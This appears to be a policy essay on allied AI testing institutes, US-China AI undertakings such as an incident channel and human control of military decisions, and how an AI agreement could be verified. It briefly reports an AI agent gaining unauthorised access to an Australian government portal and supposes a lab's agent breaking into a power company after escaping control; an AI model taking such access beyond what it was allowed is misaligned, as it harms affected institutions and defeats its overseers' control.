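The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because a model that finds software flaws could find them in American government networks, and officials would want to repair those first. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its testers can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards while the company still has time to fix them. Amazon's researchers found such a weakness in Fable 5 after its release, which led to an 18-day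 shutdown.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed the request by 11 October. American companies are again free to give UK AISI early access but are not required to, and the White House could make the same request about the next model.

### Would shared tests slow the leader down?

With common tests, a company would not have to repeat testing in every country, a commercial argument that Giambertoni's RAND study also made. The time saved could matter more than the money. Suppose six governments each wanted three weeks with a model before its release. If they took turns, the company would wait 18 weeks, which could use up much of a lead of several months. If all six accepted one test, it would wait three weeks. Buyers might also trust a result more if their own government had helped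 design the test.

Opponents worry that common standards would give slower countries a way to hold back the fastest one. Kratsios argues that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" makes AI less competitive and protects established companies. The EU's membership makes this worry more concrete, because the European Commission's AI Office both helps develop the network's methods and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A voluntary method could therefore become the standard for judging whether an American company has broken European law, while Chinese companies that did not sell in Europe could ignore it.

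The network is not publicly known to have delayed any American model, although the US government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the AI Office adopted the network's methods, American companies would be better off with methods that American researchers had helped write. Concern that the network could slow American AI development is a good reason to refuse a foreign veto over releases, but not to stay out of joint tests.

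American secrecy is a more immediate obstacle to common tests. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework in August without disclosing even the measurements or the starting date. Without these details, allied institutes cannot match their tests to the framework.

### What the institutes can do without the United States

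The allied institutes do not depend much on American staff. They ran the third exercise without any, and in January 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes finished another test of whether agents leak data, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

The American centre gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent director. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Some people hope this will bring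 it more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. If that happened, allied governments would have less reason to accept an American test in place of their own.

The institutes depend much more on American models. Without the companies' help, they can write tests, check how models behave in Korean or Kiswahili, and examine any open-weight model, including the best Chinese ones, but they cannot examine a closed American model before its release. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market, but by then the public is already using it. Without earlier access, the institutes could fall far behind. The third exercise ran its hacking tests on two open-weight models that often gave up or repeated themselves, less than a year before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

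## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

China does not belong to the network of testing institutes, but American officials have begun to discuss testing with it directly. On 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments have made a few promises about AI since 2024. None is a treaty, and most are a sentence or two in statements that each side published separately.

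### Human control of nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made the statement about nuclear weapons before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed that statement.

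The Lima promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who relied on an AI system to identify an incoming attack and then ordered a strike himself would arguably have kept it, even if the warning was false. The promise was new for China, but the United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, when they promised to keep humans involved in both informing and carrying out such a decision.

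The two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva that May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the talks a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least 17 billion dollars a year in farm exports and a promise to address rare earth shortages, but does not mention AI.

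On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House left this agreement out of its own list. The leaders signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

China had its own reasons to want the talks. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says Chinese officials first saw Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Allied governments had much the same worry a month later, when Washington cut off their access to Mythos.

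### The incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held the first round of the new dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Handling AI alongside trade gives it the attention of senior officials such as Bessent. It also makes a concession on AI easier to exchange for one on tariffs or soybeans, which some allies have reason to fear.

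Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ slightly on the timing of the next round, which the White House scheduled "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

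The White House also wrote "super intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than the Trump administration does, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligence.

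The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory accidentally broke into an American power company. A quick warning from Beijing might persuade American officials that this was not an attack. But to send it, Chinese officials would have to admit that the laboratory had lost control of its model, and they might reveal how capable the model was.

The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A 1971 American-Soviet agreement was more exact, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk starting a nuclear war. A channel also works only if both sides are willing to answer, and in February 2023 China's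 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

That problem may explain another part of the September agreement. The two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if a military system malfunctioned, even though it is not specifically about AI.

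### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's Russian-language report adds that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint commitment, and the passage does not mention weapons.

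BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails". It is unclear who used that phrase or what the guardrails are. BigGo Finance mostly compiles other outlets' news, so its headline is weak evidence of an agreement.

The military undertaking comes from an interview that Bessent gave to the broadcaster CNBC the next day, which AsiaOne quotes. He described it in three ways:

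- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different rules. An officer who launched a swarm of drones that chose their own targets would satisfy the last version but break the first. The first also seems to forbid the automatic guns on many American warships, which can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. The American armed forces are unlikely to give up these guns, so Bessent probably meant something closer to the last version.

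Neither government has explained how the undertaking will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The White House does not appear to have published a text by early December. Bessent attended the meeting and had little reason to invent an agreement, but he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

### What Trump and Xi want

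In his Shenzhen speech, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. He said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). In September he had agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

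Xi speaks more warmly of coordination than Trump does, and his government wants the United Nations to be the main forum for global AI rules (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump's officials reject that role for the UN. Talks between the two governments suit both leaders because Trump can avoid global rules and Xi can appear as an equal partner in managing AI.

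Each side has also suspected the other of using safety concerns to slow it down. Before the September summit, Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. By then, Amodei was arguing that strict regulation of frontier AI would require cooperation with China, though he still wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power.

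### How firm the undertakings are

| Undertaking | Who put it in writing | How specific it is | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Both governments | Covers one decision, with "control" undefined | Hardly, because command systems are secret |
| Prudent development of military AI, November 2024 | The White House, at least | Vague | No |
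| A dialogue on AI, May and September 2026 | China in May, both in September | Sets a month for the next round | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Both governments | "Incident" undefined | Only if it learns of an incident that the other side hid |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Apparently neither | Bessent gave three versions | Hardly |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Apparently neither | No published content | No |

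Neither government has announced any inspections, or any penalty for breaking these promises. The promise to keep talking requires the least and is the easiest to check, but it is still unclear whether officials held a separate round of talks in November or counted the leaders' meeting as one.

The promises about weapons matter most and are the hardest to check. The United States can count Chinese missile silos by satellite, but it cannot tell from the images whether a general or a computer program chooses the targets. Whether such promises are still worth having depends partly on how far each side can trust the other.

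These commitments do not restrict the race. Neither government has promised to train smaller models, delay a release or share its computing power. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right that such agreements can coexist with competition, as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while continuing to build missiles.

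### The allies outside the room

There is no public sign that American officials consulted Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or the EU before making these agreements, though diplomats may have briefed them privately. Official reactions to the AI undertakings from Tokyo, Seoul and Brussels are hard to find. Their silence is weak evidence of approval, but these governments have little reason to oppose the content. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, 35 governments, including American allies such as South Korea and the Netherlands, endorsed a declaration on military AI that stressed human responsibility for weapons. The United States and China both declined to join, but if Bessent's account is right, they have since agreed on that principle with each other.

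Testing could cause more resentment among allies. Two months after the White House tried to put American testers ahead of Britain's, Bessent offered to discuss testing methods with China. He may have meant general methods, which would reveal little, but allied institutes could reasonably ask for at least as much as China gets.

The incident channel has a similar gap, because the September agreement gives American officials a way to tell Beijing about an incident but does not require them to tell the country affected. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com. If something like that happened again on a larger scale, American officials would probably tell Canberra, since Australia is a close intelligence partner. A country without such ties, such as Brazil or Indonesia, could be less sure of being told. Brookings lists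 expanding the dialogue to other countries among the questions still to settle.

Allies also benefit from the talks. They would suffer badly in a war between the United States and China, and their factories need Chinese rare earths. The truce that suspended China's widest controls on these metals now runs to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But a Japanese or German manufacturer could lose that relief because of a dispute between Washington and Beijing that its own government had no part in. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but that would not reassure an ally planning beyond Trump's term.

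### Taiwan

Taiwan has the most to lose from a bargain between the two leaders. In Lima, Biden's White House restated American policy on Taiwan, including opposition to changes in the status quo by either side, in the same document as the nuclear promise. The fact sheet for Trump's Beijing summit does not mention Taiwan, although the leaders reportedly discussed it at length in private (The Federal, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*).

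Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi called Taiwan the most important issue between China and the United States and warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if they mishandled it. He also said his impression was that the United States understood China's position. In Shenzhen, Xi again told Trump to act correctly on Taiwan to avoid serious upheaval in relations.

The omission could be harmless, since the fact sheet was mostly a list of trade deals and did not mention AI either. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives evidence that US policy had not changed. Trump said that "nothing's changed", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and several other officials said the same. In May, the acting navy secretary told Congress that arms sales to Taiwan had paused because the munitions were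 needed for the Iran war, but Taiwan's government said it had received no notice of a change.

Harding also wrote in June that if the administration delayed arms sales to Taiwan as part of a negotiation with China, American policy would have changed, whatever officials said. By September the White House was still holding up the large arms package that Trump had called a negotiating chip. Nobody has shown that it did so at Xi's request, and a munitions shortage could plausibly explain the delay. But the delay makes official reassurances less convincing than they were in June. Delaying the sales at China's request would also come close to breaking a 1982 American assurance that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on them.

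The experts in DigiChina's forum disagree about how exposed Taiwan is. Feifei Hung argues that Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on talks it is not part of. Aidan Powers-Riggs argues, in effect, that Trump cannot reduce American support for the island without endangering his own AI ambitions, which depend on chips from TSMC. Powers-Riggs has the better argument about outright abandonment. But China is more likely to get smaller concessions, such as a delayed arms package or a change in diplomatic wording, and these would not stop TSMC from making chips.

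### The Miami summit

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up most of the meeting, because they still have to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens when the trade truce expires on 10 January.

Neither government has announced a new agreement on AI for the G20 summit in Miami. The leaders could still usefully publish one text of the military undertaking in both languages, name the offices that will run the incident channel, or include AI in the action plan they agreed to write in Shenzhen. Japan, South Korea and the EU are G20 members, unlike Taiwan, so their leaders will have a chance to ask Trump what he has promised.

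## Can agreements with authoritarian states be trusted?

An agreement that limited how fast the United States and China could build AI would require much more trust than the promises Trump and Xi have made so far, which are not subject to inspection. Many people in Washington think such an agreement would be worse than none, because China would break it while the United States complied. If they are wrong, the United States is asking its allies to make sacrifices for a race that negotiation might limit.

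### The case against signing

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, calls any agreement that limited Chinese AI "impossible to verify". He also thinks China would be unlikely to keep it. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank in Washington, advises Trump to talk but not to sign anything. Combined with Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive, their argument runs roughly like this:

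1. A government that controls its press, courts and scientists can hide a breach more easily than a democracy can.
2. Its leaders have little to fear from voters or judges if the breach comes out.
3. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring a very large gain, perhaps a lasting military advantage.
4. Outsiders cannot easily observe AI development, so they would probably miss the cheating.
5. Therefore an agreement would bind only the democracies that signed it.

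R Street's argument rests mostly on how hard AI is to observe: "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and that some Chinese military strategists blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. Harding finds it ironic that China asked both sides to "honor our words" in May while it was stealing American trade secrets and smuggling American chips.

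The conclusion also depends on an assumption that its supporters rarely defend, which is that democracies keep their own agreements.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

R Street's best example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a huge expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls this the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has run. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat had about forty research and production sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, and about half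 of its staff did work on cures and antidotes.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, still denied that the programme existed. His Russian successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and let American and British experts visit some civilian sites, but the Russian military kept them out of its laboratories by arguing over the rules for visits. Russia now officially denies that the programme existed.

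This case supports much of the argument against signing. The Soviet Union kept the programme secret for nearly two decades, and probably only a handful of men at the top of the state knew its full extent. A Chinese diplomat could likewise promise restraint in AI without knowing what a military laboratory was doing.

But the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the verification provisions from Britain's original draft, and in 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added some. President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969 for the United States' own reasons, so the convention did not disarm the country while its rival cheated. In the late 1960s, the US government also ran a secret campaign that falsely implied it still had a hidden programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas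 call this "a horrendous mistake", since it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating too.

### The promise to stop stealing trade secrets

The closest precedent for an AI agreement with China is from September 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial gain. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The two sides also planned to meet twice a year to review how well they responded to each other's requests for help against malicious hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

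The security company FireEye studied 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of active operations against American targets fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, and then to a handful after the agreement, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Its list of possible causes includes Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the US indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. American newspapers also reported in the weeks before Xi's visit that Obama was preparing sanctions.

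Some of the hacking may have moved elsewhere or become harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

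In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the anti-hacking agreement, although attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. China denied the charge (South China Morning Post, *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*). Christopher Painter, the State Department's former top cyber diplomat, told Inside Cybersecurity that the evidence of a breach was unclear and that the United States had given up nothing to get the promise.

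China most likely cut back on theft while it feared sanctions and increased it again as relations worsened, though nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure. A promise that reduces theft for two or three years is worth having if the United States gives up nothing for it, but it would be much less useful if the United States had slowed its own work in return.

The case also shows that private companies can help check an agreement. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that FireEye's figures may have kept a few ambiguous attacks from dominating American debate. Without them, any new Chinese attack could have looked like proof that the promise had failed.

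### The illegal gas from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to stop nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. In 2018 an international team led by American government scientists reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later, another team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, investigators from an environmental group had found Chinese factories that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

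The Chinese government at first said it had found little illegal production. It then raided factories, prosecuted some of their owners and built more monitoring stations. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level.

There is no good evidence that the government ordered the cheating. The factories wanted a cheaper chemical, and local officials either missed the cheating or ignored it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if a Chinese company hid a training run from regulators. But China's control of its press did not help the factories, because the gas blew across the sea to monitoring stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island. Scientists in those two countries, both US allies, could measure it without Chinese permission.

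China also lost little from the correction, since it gave up some low-cost foam but no military advantage. An AI laboratory that seemed close to a breakthrough would have more powerful protectors than foam producers had.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, to check what left the factories.

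Gorbachev's government kept a missile treaty that had inspectors while it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. The difference is hard to explain by the type of government, because the leaders, courts and press were the same in both cases. Verification does not explain the whole difference, because Gorbachev also wanted to get rid of the missiles and may have had less control over the biologists.

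Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, and Russia denied it and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. Russia did not change its policy after five years of argument, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Officials in the Trump administration also disliked the treaty because China had never signed it and had built many missiles of the kind it banned.

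American intelligence found the breach without inspectors, but neither the United States nor its allies had a penalty severe enough to make the Russian government give up the missile.

### When democracies leave

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran limited its production of enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was staying within the main limits. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and did not cover Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them.

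Britain, France and Germany had helped to negotiate the nuclear deal with Iran and wanted to keep it after the United States withdrew. They set up a company to handle trade with Iran outside the reach of American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project because it could not risk losing access to American banks. The allies learned that the United States could abandon an agreement and then stop their companies from doing the business it allowed.

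The United States left the Iran nuclear deal openly, which is better than cheating in secret because the other side at least knows where it stands. The deal was also a political commitment that the US Senate had never approved. But Iran had already shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, so this was little comfort to the Iranians. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would survive the next American election.

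Democracies have also violated treaties while still party to them. R Street uses Japan's conduct under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers, as a warning. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and it had cheated before then. But the United States also converted two battle cruisers into carriers of about 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists both countries' violations.

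### What researchers have found about promises

Political scientists have long argued that democratic leaders can make believable threats because voters punish them for backing down, a punishment they call an audience cost. In 2008 Jessica Weeks pointed out that some dictators face an audience too, made up of party officials or generals who can remove them. Their power to do so depends on whether the leader personally controls the security services and appointments.

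Weeks tested this on more than 1,500 military disputes between 1946 and 1999. If a country's threats are credible, its targets should resist less often. She estimated that targets resisted about 27 per cent of the time when the threat came from a democracy or a single-party state such as China or the Soviet Union, and 48 per cent of the time when it came from a "personalist" regime, in which one man controls the police and the top jobs.

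Weeks's finding weakens the claim that autocrats answer to nobody, but it may be less reassuring about China now than it was in 2008. Xi has removed the limit on presidential terms and purged much of the military leadership, which moves China towards personal rule. Weeks also studied threats, which leaders make in public, and the officials who might punish Xi for backing down from a threat could well approve of a secret breach that made China stronger. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimated audience costs country by country, found that a free press, which China lacks, matters in addition to the type of regime.

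Research is divided on whether democracies are more reliable allies than other states. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states honoured about three quarters of their alliance commitments between 1816 and 1944. Non-democracies were more likely to break their promises, but so were major powers, a group that today includes both the United States and China. *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (Gartzke and Gleditsch 2004) found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war. Gartzke and Gleditsch argue that elections bring in governments that did not make the original promise and may not value it.

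Nieman and Gibler's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (2023) found that a state's reliability depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to break its word, not on its domestic institutions. This evidence doesn't establish how China would treat an arms control agreement with a rival, but it gives little support to a simple rule that democracies keep promises and autocracies break them.

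Counting kept promises can also be misleading. Governments may comply with most treaties because they sign only those that require little change. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would without it.

They illustrate the point with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a time. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect cuts deeper than about 37 per cent. As tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so deeper treaties need harsher punishment.

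By this standard, the early Montreal Protocol was shallow, because producers were already willing to make most of the cuts. The American-Soviet nuclear agreements of the 1970s were also shallow, because they let both sides carry on with most of their plans. Downs and colleagues accept that the INF Treaty was deeper, but suspect that the Soviet Union was already changing so much that it would have disarmed to some extent anyway.

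Democracies also seem to choose commitments that are easy to keep. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, found that alliances among democracies more often promise consultation than automatic military help. The current commitments between Washington and Beijing also require little, so even years of compliance would be little evidence of whether either government would keep a limit on AI training.

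### What inspectors could check

An agreement could limit or monitor the equipment used to build AI systems, even though R Street is right that nobody can measure a system's ability by counting its parameters. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computing. Inspectors would compare chip inventories, data centres and records of how the chips were used.

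Chips are the best place to start verifying an agreement, because few factories can make advanced ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, since a secret data centre could be hard to find. TSMC knows how many processors it has made, and the memory companies know how many stacks they have sold, so allied firms hold much of the evidence that inspectors would need. Their records would not cover processors made in Chinese factories or show where smuggled ones ended up.

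*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would place continuous checks inside declared data centres. Inspectors could measure electricity, heat and network traffic, which differ depending on whether a data centre is training a large model or answering users' questions. The drafters point out that governments already monitor private businesses continuously, for example through American food safety inspectors.

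The chips could produce the records. A chip can cryptographically sign a statement about what it has run, so an operator could not alter the log unnoticed. In principle, the signed statement could show that a run stayed below the limit without revealing how the laboratory trained the model.

By a rough calculation, inspectors would be looking for tens of thousands of chips. Suppose the limit is 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. An H200 chip has a maximum speed of 990 trillion operations a second, but large training runs often achieve only about 40 per cent of a chip's maximum. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 29,000 H200s to reach the limit in 100 days. Together with cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town.

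That is hard to hide from someone who knows where to look, but it is small compared with a national stock of chips. If China had a million such chips and inspectors failed to account for 3 per cent of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for the run. If better methods let the laboratory train the same model with a third of the computing, it would need fewer than 10,000 chips and about 13 megawatts. The run would also fall below the limit, so the laboratory would not have to declare anything.

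Daley lists other ways to get around such an agreement. A laboratory could split a training run among several companies or countries. It could also improve a finished model without a new training run by giving it more computing time to reason about each question. For these reasons, he would use monitoring to give early warning rather than to cap what AI can do.

### What exists in 2026

Most of the tools for verifying an agreement already exist separately. Private researchers publish estimates of computing capacity based on satellite images of large data centres and their power supplies. Customers can verify that Nvidia's newer data-centre chips are running approved software. G42 is offering to do something similar for a partner with its system for tracking American chips in the Gulf.

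No international body combines these tools to check an AI agreement. The United States and China have no shared chip inventory, no inspectors in each other's data centres and no rule on what would count as a serious breach. Daley notes that researchers have tested ways to limit what a check reveals, but only on six narrow tasks, not across a whole system that a hostile state was trying to defeat. McGuire's phrase "impossible to verify" fairly describes what anyone could do this year, but it is too strong as a permanent judgement.

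Spying makes verification harder. A data centre may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips, so an inspector who checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country could mobilise for war. The host then restricts access, which increases the other side's doubts and leads it to demand more access. Better AI for analysing the data helps inspectors check compliance, but also helps them work out secrets from harmless-looking records.

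Governments cannot determine scientifically how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on physics. That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

It is unclear whether China would let inspectors in. Chatham House, a British think tank, lists China's resistance to verification among the barriers to AI governance, along with America's reluctance to constrain its own industry. But China already accepts international inspections of its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a recent call by Xi for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". That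 is only a speech, but proposing a specific inspection would test whether China would act on it.

The distrust is mutual. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that Chinese officials cannot separate tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that own them. She accepts that an unverified Chinese pledge offers Washington "scant reassurance". In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks American laboratories use China as an excuse, since the strongest pressure on them seems to come from each other.

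### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every breach if the chance of detection is high enough. Suppose a government gains 10 points if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses 30 if inspectors catch the breach in time to stop it. If *p* is the chance of detection, the government's expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. It should therefore expect to lose by cheating once *p* is above one quarter.

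In general, if the gain is *G* and the loss is *L*, the probability of detection has to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*). In the table, the loss stays at 30 while the gain rises.

| Gain if nobody notices | Cost if caught in time | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | More than 25% |
| 30 | 30 | More than 50% |
| 90 | 30 | More than 75% |
| 270 | 30 | More than 90% |

Almost no inspection system could be good enough if secretly building superintelligence would bring the decisive power that Aschenbrenner expects, but a fairly unreliable one might be enough if the gain were only a few months of commercial advantage.

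Longer breaches are more likely to be discovered. If each year of cheating carries a 10 per cent chance of discovery, three years carry a 27 per cent chance, just enough to deter cheating for the smallest prize in the table. A one-year breach would still be worth the risk. Discovery may also come too late to undo the gain, because a laboratory can copy a finished model in minutes. If the cheating state keeps the 10 points and then loses 30, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from a quarter to a third. With a prize of 90, even certain detection would not deter it, because it would still be 60 points ahead.

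Governments could therefore try to increase the punishment for violations instead of improving inspections. The allies could help by agreeing in advance to stop selling China chipmaking machines, parts and memory chips if it broke the agreement. But each export control they impose now leaves them less trade to cut off later. One of the few large penalties left is ending ASML's servicing of Chinese chipmakers' machines, which the MATCH Act would already restrict.

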